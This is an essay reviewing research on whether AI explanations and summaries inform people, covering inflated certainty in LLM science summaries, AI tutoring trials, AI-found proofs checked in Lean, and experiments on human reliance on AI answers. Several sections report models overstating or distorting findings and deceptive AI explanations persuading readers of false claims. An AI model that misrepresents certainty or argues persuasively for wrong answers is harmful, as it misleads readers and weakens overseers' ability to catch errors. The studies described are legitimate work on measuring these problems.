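Most people who ask AI about science want to know what researchers have already found. Even when a summary gets every fact right, it can suggest that a result applies to more people than the study covered. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, looked for this in 4,900 summaries that ten models wrote of papers from leading journals. They counted a conclusion as broad if it did any of the following:

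- described a whole category of people or things, as in "parental warmth is protective", without limiting the claim to those studied
- put a result in the present tense, as if it held in general
- recommended an action

Peters and Chin-Yee give the example of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug. The original paper reported that either of two doses, taken once a week, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, whether or not they were taking certain other drugs. Meta's Llama 3.3 summarised this as showing that dulaglutide is "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease. A doctor who read only the summary wouldn't learn how long the trial lasted or what the drug was compared with.

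Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a broad conclusion. The table shows how many of the summaries had one when the researchers only asked for a summary, and when they also told the model not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 | 89 | 93 |

Asking for accuracy made the summaries worse for every model except Claude. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared three models' summaries of full medical articles with summaries that experts wrote for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries.

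Some of these changes are harmless. Rewording the finding that coffee "did not result in" more extra heartbeats to say that it "does not significantly increase" them counts as broadening, but few readers would be misled. Peters and Chin-Yee checked only whether the original text had made the broader claims, not whether those claims were justified.

*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether newer models have a related fault, changing how certain a claim sounds. The models rewrote single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports, and another model compared the certainty of each rewrite with that of the original. Its judgments matched the average view of a group of human raters better than a typical individual rater's did.

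When asked to rewrite a scientific finding as newspaper text, Claude Opus 4.7 changed how certain the finding sounded 56 percent of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash 70 percent. Both raised the certainty more often than they lowered it. GPT-5.4 changed it 46 percent of the time but mostly lowered it. Most of the smaller models tended to raise it. By the same measure, real news stories about these findings changed the certainty 24 percent of the time, but the comparison is rough because journalists had other information and aims. When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased radiology sentences, 20 percent sounded more certain after one rewrite and 40 percent after five.

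Claude was the most careful model family in Peters and Chin-Yee's tests but not in these, perhaps because newspaper style encourages phrases like "scientists have discovered". There is also no easy fix. Peters and Chin-Yee found that setting the temperature to zero, which makes the choice of words as predictable as possible, greatly reduced broad conclusions, but Belem and colleagues found that it made models less faithful to the original text's certainty. Telling models to keep the meaning, add nothing and preserve the original certainty reduced the share of distorted news rewrites from 64 to 42 percent on average. These instructions also made increases in certainty about as rare as decreases, but a reader of any one rewrite still couldn't tell whether the certainty had changed.

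The original text may be misleading too. *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (2026) cites manual checks of trials that failed to confirm their hypothesis, which found "spin" in 47 to 71 percent of abstracts, depending on the field. Spin is presenting results in a way that misleads readers about how well the treatment worked. A faithful summary would repeat the spin. To correct it, a model would have to criticise the study, and models are worse at that than at reporting what a study says. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) found that GPT-5 models were indistinguishable from experts across structured tasks on papers about microbes and cancer, but still needed to improve at criticising methods and spotting contradictions.

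Readers may not notice that AI has changed a text. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) passed two texts about artificial sweeteners, one cautious and one assertive, through a long chain of AI rewrites. People found the final version of each more credible than the original.

### What students remember without the AI

Researchers have to test people without the AI to find out whether its explanations taught them anything. Meta-analyses, which pool many trials, are a poor guide at present. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) reports on an audit that found serious flaws in meta-analyses of AI in education, all 39 of which had reported positive results for AI.

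*The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), a November review from Stanford University's AI Hub for Education, is more selective. Walker, Fesler and colleagues kept only the 52 of 1,686 papers that gave strong evidence of cause and effect. In these studies, students seem more likely to learn when they use AI to understand something than when they use it to produce their work, but neither use consistently improves learning.

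A trial with 994 Turkish high school students showed that AI can improve performance during practice but reduce learning. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) summarises the results, which Bastani and colleagues first reported in 2024. Over a term, some students practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a GPT-4 tutor and some without AI. The chatbot improved performance during practice by 48 percent and the tutor by 127 percent. On a later test without AI, the chatbot group did 17 percent worse than students who had practised without AI. The tutor, which according to Walker and colleagues used guidance from teachers and withheld the answers, largely avoided this harm.

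Ordinary chatbots can help, though. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, randomly assigned American undergraduates (211, according to Walker and colleagues) to study and write an essay on an unfamiliar technical topic, using either AI or traditional resources. Everyone then took a test without AI, and another a week later. Students who had used AI scored higher on the first test and kept a smaller advantage on the second. The gains lasted for students who had mainly asked AI for explanations but faded for those who had it write for them.

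This difference fits the Stanford review's distinction, but the students chose how to use the AI. Those who asked for explanations may have been more interested in the topic and might have remembered more anyway. The essays also show why researchers need the later test. Students who had AI draft for them handed in better essays at first, but Walker and colleagues report that this advantage disappeared when the students wrote another essay unaided.

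Making students work for the answer, as the Turkish tutor did, may not always be the best approach. In a trial also in the Stanford review, Cao and colleagues gave 199 American college students feedback from GPT-5 on practice tasks. Some got the correct answer and an explanation at once, while others got encouragement and hints first. The students who got the answer at once did better on the test afterwards, although those who got hints felt more encouraged and more independent. Walker and colleagues suspect that the quality of the guidance matters more than whether the tool holds back the answer. The Turkish tutor's guidance came from teachers, while GPT-5 wrote its own hints.

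The order of exercises can also affect how much students learn with an AI tutor. In a five-month programming course, Chung and colleagues gave 770 Taiwanese high school students the same AI tutor. For one group, a program chose each next exercise based on how the student was working. For the other, the exercises followed a fixed order from easy to hard. The adaptive order raised scores on an unaided exam by 0.15 standard deviations, which would move an average student from the 50th to about the 56th percentile. Since both groups had the same tutor, its explanations can't account for the difference.

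In many other trials, AI hints and tutoring taught students no more than ordinary practice websites or fixed materials did. Most of the trials involved university students, and the follow-up tests that showed lasting gains came within about a week, so the results are weak evidence of what a school pupil will know at the end of the year.

### Feeling informed and being informed

People have an illusion of understanding when they think they know more than a test shows. Researchers measure it by asking people to estimate their test score, then comparing the estimate with the actual score. Someone who thinks they got 17 questions right but got 13 has overestimated by 4.

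Koch describes two experiments by Fernandes and colleagues, with 246 and 452 participants, that used this method on logic problems from the American law school entrance test. In the first, people with access to a language model scored about 3 points better than a reference group but overestimated their score by about 4 points. People also overestimate themselves without AI, so AI doesn't account for the whole gap. Normally the weakest performers overestimate themselves the most, but with AI this pattern flattened or disappeared. A teacher could therefore be wrong to expect stronger students to judge themselves more accurately than weaker ones when both use AI.

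This experiment measured how people judged work they had done with the AI's help, not what they understood afterwards. Researchers can study that separately by comparing readers' opinions of an explanation with their test results. Shymanski and colleagues' pension experiment made this comparison and found that empty explanations satisfied people about as well as informative ones. The Stanford review includes similar cases. In one trial, 50 student teachers in Germany analysed physics data with either an AI chatbot or a spreadsheet. The chatbot's users enjoyed the work more and thought the method more effective, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how much they learned.

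Studies of AI-written plain-language summaries of medical research have had mixed results. *ReLay* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which readers rated AI summaries about as highly as human ones but understood them less well. In *ReLay*'s own experiment, 50 adults without medical training read three expert-written summaries. For three other papers, they asked a chatbot based on GPT-5.2 at least three questions, and it then wrote a summary for them. They understood the chatbot's summaries better and also liked them more.

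Asking questions gave the readers extra time with the topic before they saw the summary, so the chatbot's wording may not explain all of the improvement. Everyone also read the expert summaries first, so they could have improved with practice. Chan and colleagues found no steady improvement within either half of the experiment, which makes practice a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out.

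Some experiments have reduced the illusion. Koch cites work by von Zahn and colleagues in which people judged their own abilities better and made better choices about what to leave to an AI when explanations showed how its reasoning differed from theirs. A student who has already worked out an answer can compare it with the AI's solution and find the step that went wrong. Koch therefore suggests asking users for their own prediction before showing them the AI's reasoning.

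Giving people feedback on their answers also helps. In an experiment by Li and colleagues that Koch describes, participants became more confident in their own judgment when the AI sounded confident, and stayed more confident after the AI was gone. Immediate feedback weakened this effect but didn't remove it. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations increased people's confidence in the AI's answers without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

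### Learning from a machine without words

People can also learn from a model that produces no explanation in words. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. Lisa Schut and colleagues wanted to know whether the best players could learn chess concepts from it.

The researchers searched AlphaZero's activations for patterns that distinguished the positions where it chose one line of play from those where it chose another. Each pattern was a candidate concept. To check whether a concept could be taught, they trained an earlier, weaker version of the program on example positions and tested whether it then chose better moves in new positions of the same kind. They also discarded concepts that human games already expressed well.

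Four top grandmasters then each tried to find the best move in positions that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's calculations for those positions, and tried new ones. They received no written account of any concept, but all four did better on the final positions than on the first set. The study had only four players and no comparison group, so the improvement may have come from practice rather than from studying AlphaZero's calculations.

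The new positions tested whether a player could apply an idea, as the unaided tests did for students. A plausible explanation of the idea earned no marks. But a grandmaster brings decades of experience to each example. A beginner shown the same moves would probably not know which features of the position to notice, and might need someone to point them out.

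## Can people come to understand proofs that AI has found?

A computer can check every step of a mathematical proof, so people can be certain that a theorem is true without knowing why. In autumn 2026, AI systems solved several famous problems faster than mathematicians could study the solutions. Researchers simplified one of these proofs within days. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is much harder to follow, and its most difficult part still exists mainly as computer code.

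### How Lean checks a proof

Mathematicians usually write proofs in ordinary language and symbols, leaving out steps that other experts can fill in. Errors can go unnoticed in those gaps. Lean is a language for writing proofs with nothing left out. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) dates it to 2013. The author writes the definitions, theorem and steps in Lean. A small program called the kernel then uses fixed rules to check that each step follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier results, and rejects the proof if any step fails. Authors can build on Mathlib, a shared library of results already proved in Lean.

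A proof can pass this check without explaining much. For example, if you cube any whole number n and subtract n, the result is always a multiple of 6. One way to prove this is to try only 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, because whether the result is a multiple of 6 depends only on the remainder when n is divided by 6. These give 0, 0, 6, 24, 60 and 120, which are all multiples of 6. The proof is complete, but the result still looks like a coincidence.

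Another proof rewrites n³ − n as (n − 1) × n × (n + 1). These are three consecutive numbers, so one of them is a multiple of 3 and at least one is even. Lean would accept either proof, but the second helps more with a new problem, such as showing that the product of four consecutive numbers is always a multiple of 24. Solving new problems is one way researchers test understanding.

### The Riemann hypothesis

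The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is the conjecture that the points where a function called the zeta function equals zero all lie on a single line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. If it is true, the error in a standard estimate of how many primes lie below a given number can grow only slightly faster than the square root of that number. For example, there are 78,498 primes below one million, and the estimate is about 130 too high.

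Levent Alpöge, who works as a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the hypothesis with Claude and made the proof public on 20 November 2026. It also covers the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a family of related functions called Dirichlet L-functions. Maier (2026) reports in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that there was no paper, only a four-page note and the Lean code. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, puts the code at 175,187 files and about 17 million lines.

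The next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct. They had checked four things:

1. The formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. It was already part of Mathlib, and experts had examined it carefully.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same output.
3. The theorem that the code proves is identical to Mathlib's statement. Two independent tools compared them.
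4. Every step is valid. Several checkers, which different people had written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, assuming standard set theory is sound. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) reports that one checker took under 28 minutes to verify the whole proof.

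Mathematicians did not learn from any of this why the hypothesis holds. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician and prominent advocate of Lean: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

Alpöge, who had guided the search, couldn't yet explain all of the proof either. He said that Claude had outpaced him near the end and that he hadn't mastered much of the surrounding mathematics. He promised to study the argument and write it up properly, and he expected it to become far simpler. Claude could produce a long written version, but *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) quotes Alpöge as calling this a "massive unreadable travesty of 'slop'" that would be inappropriate to post.

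An earlier result came with more explanation. In August, someone asked Claude to prove the hypothesis, and it found something new about the zeta function. According to Anthropic, Claude offered to write a paper and recommended that a number theorist check the findings. Alpöge and a colleague, Ralph Furman, then studied how the findings related to earlier work.

### How long is the proof?

Alpöge wrote in his note that the written version was more than 250,000 pages long, and commentators repeated the figure, including Häggström (2026) in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*. Three days later, Alpöge called it a joke. *« C'était une blague »* (Imperatrice, 2026) reports that he apologised and admitted his code was full of junk. In the post that Landymore quotes, Alpöge wrote that he found big numbers "extremely hilarious" and suggested that he had made the text as long as he could. Landymore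 gives the true length as 60,000 pages but cites no source, so that figure is also doubtful.

The original proof's 17 million lines of code are a poor guide to how much anyone has to understand. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of the same theorems. Rubinstein reports that it comes in a compact edition of about 76,000 lines and a readable edition of about 300,000. The compact edition passed all his checks and is over 200 times shorter than the original, so most of the original's length did not come from the difficulty of the theorems. The readable edition is about four times as long as the compact one, which suggests that the shortest version of a proof is not the easiest to read.

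### What mathematicians understand so far

The overall plan of the proof is fairly clear. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online atlas by Bartosz Naskręcki, divides the argument into 14 components and links them to the Lean code. In outline, it has three steps:

1. Certain sums measure how far the primes up to $x$ depart from what mathematicians expect. The proof combines such sums and shows that the total is at most $x^{1/2+9\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ can be any small positive number. This holds for every $x$ in certain ranges from $Y$ to $Y^{3/2}$, and there are such ranges however far out one looks.
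2. A zero to the right of the line would push the total above this limit somewhere in those ranges. There is therefore no such zero.
3. The zeros are symmetric about the line, so there are none to its left either.

Number theorists already understand the methods in the second and third steps. The difficulty is in the first step, which uses chains of about $\sqrt{x}$ theta lifts, each turning one highly symmetric function into another. When $x$ is one million, a chain has about 1,000 lifts. Alpöge credited Claude with the length of these chains and expected it to astonish other mathematicians.

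AI-written guides haven't yet made the first step easy to follow. Rubinstein used Claude, Codex and Gemini to produce a 265-page guide within two days of the release. It shows how the Riemann hypothesis follows from one main inequality, but it reduces that inequality to thirteen further hypotheses, none of which it fully proves. Readers have to rely on the Lean code for the rest. Rubinstein acknowledges this and calls the guide a work in progress. McBurnett lists two later attempts: a 45-page outline of the shortened proof, also from Rubinstein, and a 73-page account that Claude drafted for Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University. Adriazola's account identifies the steps that readers still have to take on trust.

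Other people have mapped which areas of mathematics the proof uses. For *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, the neuroscientist Tony Zador used Claude to compare five proofs written in Lean, three of which people had found. The Riemann proof drew on the most fields, 12 of the 35 on the map, and 29 percent of the links between its steps crossed between fields. These figures are rough because the method sorted files by their names and the names of the results inside them. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, another online map, labels files by the terms they use, but its labels match a language model's reading of the files only about half the time. Maps like these can help a mathematician decide which experts to ask, but they don't explain the argument.

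Nobody appears to have tested what readers learn from any of this material, but there are some indirect signs of progress. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that hundreds of mathematicians came to a talk in Cambridge on 1 December. McBurnett reports that within ten days the company Axiom had extended the method to whole families of related functions, although its result still depends on three published theorems. Extending a method would normally show that someone understood it, but it is weaker evidence when AI may have done much of the work.

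Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, warns that AI tools often dwell on trivial steps and pass quickly over the new ideas. They can also make a text too smooth. When a person writes up a proof, an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark can signal that the next part is hard. If a model removes these signals, the proof becomes easy to read but hard to learn from. This could add to the illusion of understanding found in other studies of AI explanations.

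Models can write good proofs of smaller results, though. Tao describes a test called First Proof, in which experts graded AI solutions to ten unpublished research problems for correctness and exposition. On seven problems, at least one of the four systems produced a solution that needed at most minor revisions.

### Two results that were easier to follow

In October, OpenAI's models refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a logic problem called 3-SAT. Each rule in a 3-SAT problem lists three conditions, such as "A is true" or "B is false", at least one of which must hold. The task is to decide whether all the rules can hold at once. Under the hypothesis, the time this takes must grow exponentially, with each extra variable multiplying the work by roughly a fixed factor. The refutation came with a Lean proof, and Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October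 2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

Simplifying a proof requires working out which parts of it matter, so it is better evidence of understanding than writing a long summary. The subject may have made this proof easier to understand, because refuting the hypothesis means finding a faster method, and a person can follow a method step by step on a small problem. Researchers may also have used AI to find the simplifications, so we can't easily tell how much of the insight was theirs.

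On 2 December, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settled the invariant subspace problem. An operator is a rule that moves the points of a space, and a subspace is invariant if the rule never moves a point out of it. When a globe spins, points on the plane of the equator stay on that plane. The problem asked whether every bounded linear operator on a standard kind of infinite-dimensional space has an invariant subspace, other than trivial ones such as the whole space. Claude constructed an operator that has none. The blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras reports that Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument and that a formal version passed computer checks (*Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, December 2026).

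An expert can read five pages from start to finish, and a counterexample gives them one object to examine. They may still wonder how anyone would think of it, but they can work through the argument themselves, which nobody can realistically do with 17 million lines of code. So not everything AI discovers is as hard to understand as the Riemann proof. The difficulty depends on the argument and on whether anyone has written it up for people.

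### Does a proof have to be understood?

De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof serves its purpose only if people can understand and share it. Mathematicians value proofs because they give a reason to believe a theorem without relying on anyone's word, since a reader can in principle go through the argument alone. De Toffoli and Duede accept that ordinary proofs contain gaps and small mistakes, and that many mathematicians regard formal proofs as the ideal. They think the large number of AI-generated formal proofs may lead mathematicians to change that ideal.

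Someone who accepts the Riemann proof because of its certificate depends on software and on the people who ran it. This is different from taking Alpöge's word for it, because anyone with enough computing power can repeat the checks, and checkers written independently of one another agree. De Toffoli and Duede make a good case that mathematicians need more than a certificate, but that is no reason to doubt that the hypothesis is true.

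Tao's position is easier to reconcile with the certificate. He argues that mathematicians could measure progress by the problems they solved because solving them also brought other benefits, such as new techniques and trained students. AI can now solve problems without bringing those benefits. He divides the work into finding a proof, verifying it, explaining it clearly, getting other mathematicians to digest and accept it, and building it into the standard theory. If AI speeds up the early stages, unread proofs will pile up waiting for the later ones. Tao therefore wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first and more for exposition, refereeing and the other work of digesting proofs.

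He also proposes that nobody should publish a result if its authors can't give a clear, expert-level talk on it. He considers a proof that no human can properly explain "incomplete, even if it has been formally verified". Tao wrote this in August, three months before Alpöge's release. By his standard, the Riemann proof was certain but incomplete when it appeared. Tao also supports the Leiden Declaration, a set of recommendations from June 2026 that reserves credit and responsibility for humans. Claude's signature on the invariant subspace paper goes against the declaration.

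Other people put more weight on the result itself. Häggström considers the announcement a candidate for the most momentous event in the history of mathematics. A certificate also has practical value, because many theorems assume the Riemann hypothesis or its generalization. In 1976, for example, Gary Miller devised a fast test for prime numbers that was guaranteed to work only if a generalized version held. An engineer can now rely on that guarantee without understanding any of the proof.

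This partly answers Chu, who wrote in *We are materially and tactically in a bad position* (2026), on the day of the release, that people were in much the same position as the day before, fairly sure of the hypothesis but unable to prove it. People who only need the answer are better off, but those who want ideas for their next proof have gained less so far. In *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026), the number theorist Frank Calegari, who blogs as Persiflage, welcomes the proof but says that understanding is the goal, and expects people who want it to have much to look forward to.

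People may have to wait to understand proofs that AI has found. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects it to take years to distil the ideas. Alpöge expected short arguments to follow fairly quickly. The rewritten code supports his expectation that the arguments would be short, but it is too early to know how soon people will understand the first step.

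### What a checker can and cannot replace

A checker can be very useful for a proof that people wrote for other people. On the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, posted a draft proof of the generalized hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo. In *Hurried Announcement* (2026), Vakil wrote that Masullo had used no AI and that the mathematician Brian Conrad had studied the work for months and thought it looked good so far. About ninety people then used AI coding agents to translate the 940-page draft into Lean. McBurnett reports that they found 293 statements that were false as printed, and one essential step that was equivalent to the hypothesis. Unless someone can prove that step separately, the draft doesn't prove the hypothesis.

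But a person still has to read what the checker is checking. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* examines the formal statements in Alpöge's release. The one for the Riemann hypothesis came from Mathlib, but those for Dirichlet L-functions were new. They cover only zeros whose real part, one of the two coordinates that locate a zero, is strictly greater than 0. Some of these functions have zeros whose real part is exactly 0, so including those would have made the claim false. Accidentally leaving out zeros that a statement should cover is a harder mistake to catch, because Lean would still accept a correct proof of the weaker theorem.

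Lean also doesn't check the guides that people and models write about a proof, so an AI-written guide could misdescribe a step even when the proof is correct. Naskręcki's links to the code let readers check a doubtful passage, but only if they can read Lean.

A proof checker can replace trust in the explainer only when someone can state the claim formally and people agree on what the statement means. This happens mainly in mathematics, and sometimes in software, when programmers can specify exactly what a program must do. But there is no agreed way to state formally that a clause in a lease lets a landlord keep the deposit, or that a patient's symptoms justify a diagnosis. A tenant or doctor who gets an explanation from a model has to judge the reasons themselves or find someone who can.

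## Do explanations help people notice when an answer is wrong?

Most AI answers come without a proof checker, so readers often have to decide from a justification whether to believe them. In most experiments, justifications lead people to accept more of an AI's answers, both right and wrong. Some justifications also make people slightly better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but these gains are uncertain. People catch more errors when they can compare the answer with a source, or when the justification contradicts itself.

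To find out whether an explanation improves readers' judgment or only makes them more trusting, researchers deliberately include wrong answers and separately count how often people accept right answers and wrong ones.

### Exam problems that few participants could solve

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, used science and mathematics problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. Their 125 participants had finished high school, so they could follow an explanation but seldom solve the problems. Each saw eight answers from DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, and judged whether each was correct. Four were right and four were wrong. Participants earned an extra 25 cents for every correct judgment. They were in five groups of 25, each of which saw one of the following:

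- the answer only
- the answer and R1's chain of thought
- the answer and a summary of the chain of thought, which is roughly what the leading AI companies show their users
- the answer and a one-sided explanation, which argued that it was right
- the answer and a two-sided explanation, which argued both for and against it

For example, a two-sided explanation of a wrong physics answer might be that the formula is the usual one for a sliding block but leaves out the friction mentioned in the problem.

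In the study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw only the answer rejected 46.7 percent of the wrong answers. This figure is calculated from the reported accuracy, the share of all judgments that were correct (53.8 percent), and recall, the share of right answers that people accepted (60.9 percent). Because half the answers were wrong, accuracy is the average of recall and the share of wrong answers that people rejected. The share rejected is therefore twice the accuracy minus the recall, or 2 × 53.8 − 60.9 for this group. False trust is the share of accepted answers that were wrong.

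| Participants saw | Accuracy | Right answers accepted (recall) | Wrong answers rejected | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 53.8% | 60.9% | 46.7% | 47.3% |
| One-sided explanation | 58.3% | 75.0% | 41.6% | 43.9% |
| Chain of thought | 60.4% | 76.0% | 44.8% | 41.9% |
| Summary of chain of thought | 56.2% | 64.6% | 47.8% | 43.6% |
| Two-sided explanation | 60.4% | 67.7% | 53.1% | 40.9% |

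The paper's own figures for how often people accepted wrong answers differ from those derived here by little more than a percentage point.

Palod and colleagues conclude that chains of thought and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", and that only two-sided explanations made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their results only partly support this. False trust was highest in the group with no explanation, so the explanations can't have increased it. Palod and colleagues attribute this to participants' limited knowledge, but the other groups had the same kind of participants. The chain of thought also tied with the two-sided explanation for the best accuracy. Compared with people who saw only the answer, people who saw the chain of thought accepted right answers 15 percentage points more often and rejected wrong ones only 2 points less often. Even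 the summary group accepted slightly more right answers and rejected slightly more wrong ones than the answer-only group.

The group shown two-sided explanations rejected wrong answers most often, by 6 percentage points over the answer-only group and 11 over the one-sided group. Catching errors is what matters most to an overseer, but both differences could be due to chance. Each group made only about 200 judgments, half of them about wrong answers, so the difference between two groups has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, and more if some participants are generally more trusting than others. The paper's main text reports no significance tests.

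The best type of explanation also depends on how often the AI is wrong. If R1 had been right 90 percent of the time and people had still accepted correct answers and rejected wrong ones at the same rates, readers of the chain of thought would have judged 73 percent of answers correctly, and readers of two-sided explanations 66 percent. Someone who accepted every answer would have scored 90 percent without catching any errors, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well an overseer can find errors when they are rare.

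### Sources and contradictions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) ran a larger experiment, asking 308 American adults general-knowledge questions such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each participant saw eight answers from an imaginary AI called Theta, half of them wrong. Some answers came with an explanation, some with links to three sources, some with both and some with neither.

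| Theta's answer came with | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

People rejected few wrong answers in any condition, partly because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people get wrong on their own. In both this experiment and the one with one-sided explanations of exam problems, adding an explanation led people to accept over 10 percentage points more of the right answers and reject about 5 points fewer of the wrong ones. The two experiments are more convincing together than either is alone because they used different questions, models and participants.

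Both figures improved substantially only when Theta gave sources without an explanation. When it added an explanation, most of the improvement in catching wrong answers disappeared. People may have felt less need to look at the sources, but they clicked on them only slightly less often, for 25 percent of answers instead of 28, and the difference was not quite statistically significant.

Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link. Those who opened one rejected 37 percent of the wrong answers, compared with 24 percent when people had links but didn't open them. People who open links may be more careful anyway, so reading the sources might not account for the whole gap. The sources were real and mostly accurate, but links to invented or irrelevant pages could make a wrong answer look better supported than it is.

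Some explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. For example, Theta's explanation about Brazil stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live there, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is roughly half. People rejected 30.3 percent of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 16.7 percent when it was consistent. However, only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and those three questions may have been easier to judge for other reasons.

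A newer experiment by Australia's national science agency also supports giving people sources. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had people check details that an AI had extracted from news articles about conservation, such as where a study took place or what threatened the animal. About 30 percent of the details were deliberately wrong. One group received the full article, another received the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third received a language model's explanation of why the detail was right.

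The paragraphs and the explanations both saved time. People with the paragraphs judged the details about as accurately as people with the full article, but those with explanations accepted more of the false details. The experimenters had prompted the model to justify every detail, including the false ones, though its output sometimes disputed them instead. This prompt made the experiment a hard test of explanations, but a user who asks a chatbot "why is this right?" makes much the same request.

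### Persuasion, length and deception

If explanations cause overreliance by persuading people, more persuasive ones should do more harm. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* tested this with 320 participants. They read a short table of facts about someone and predicted either whether the person's income was above a threshold or whether the student would pass a course. Everyone also saw a prediction from GPT-4o, which was correct about three quarters of the time for incomes and two thirds for students. A quarter of the participants got no explanation. The others got one that GPT-4o wrote in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. After each of 20 decisions, participants learned whether they had been right.

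The researchers preregistered three hypotheses: more persuasive explanations would lower accuracy, make people follow the AI more often, and weaken the link between people's confidence and their accuracy. The results supported none of them. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions (p = 0.44), and there was no sign that the style of explanation affected how well confidence matched accuracy. People did follow the AI significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none (p = 0.03). But reliance was no higher with the persuasive explanations, and it seemed to drop with the extreme ones, perhaps because their exaggerated language put people off.

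An ordinary explanation was therefore enough to increase reliance. An analysis the researchers had not planned in advance suggests that accuracy didn't improve because people followed wrong predictions more often as well as right ones. In some conditions, the increase was larger for the wrong ones. This result is less favourable than those from the experiments with exam problems and general knowledge, where explanations increased acceptance of right answers more than of wrong ones.

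People can also trust an answer more just because its explanation is longer. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked people to estimate the probability that a model's answer was right. In one part of the study, 179 people saw answers with a statement of how sure the model was, such as "I am somewhat sure", either alone or with a short or long reason. For GPT-3.5, these versions were typically 9, 34 and 115 words long. People were more confident in the answer when the text was longer.

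Steyvers and colleagues measured how well people could tell right answers from wrong ones by calculating how often a randomly chosen right answer got a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgment scores 1. People scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the statement of confidence, a difference that could be due to chance. The models' own internal probabilities scored about 0.75 to 0.78, so the models had useful information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but people mostly couldn't get it from the explanations.

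Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, to simulate a system that writes "I am not sure" when its confidence is low. People in these cases were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but they didn't get more questions right when they had to choose an answer themselves. Even when people doubted the model's answer, they often didn't know the right one. Across the multiple-choice experiments, people who overruled the model were right 33 percent of the time, while the model had been right on 39 percent of those questions.

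In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) studied explanations that argue for false claims. They asked 1,192 people to rate 20 news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), before and after feedback from an AI. The feedback was misleading about half the time. Some participants saw only a verdict of "true" or "false", and others also saw an explanation written by GPT-3, which is much older than today's models.

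| Effect of misleading feedback on ratings (5-point scale) | Verdict alone | Further change with an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| False headlines | +0.71 | +0.32 |
| True headlines | −1.72 | −0.72 |

The verdict caused most of the harm, and the explanation increased that harm by almost half. Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. This comparison was not part of their registered plan, and the scale may partly explain the difference. Someone who already rates a true headline 4 can move up only one point after an honest explanation, but can move down three after a deceptive one.

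The trivia questions need some caution because the paper's own example is mislabeled. It counts "The black box in a plane is black" as true and the explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are orange. This mistake doesn't affect the results in the table, which come from the news headlines.

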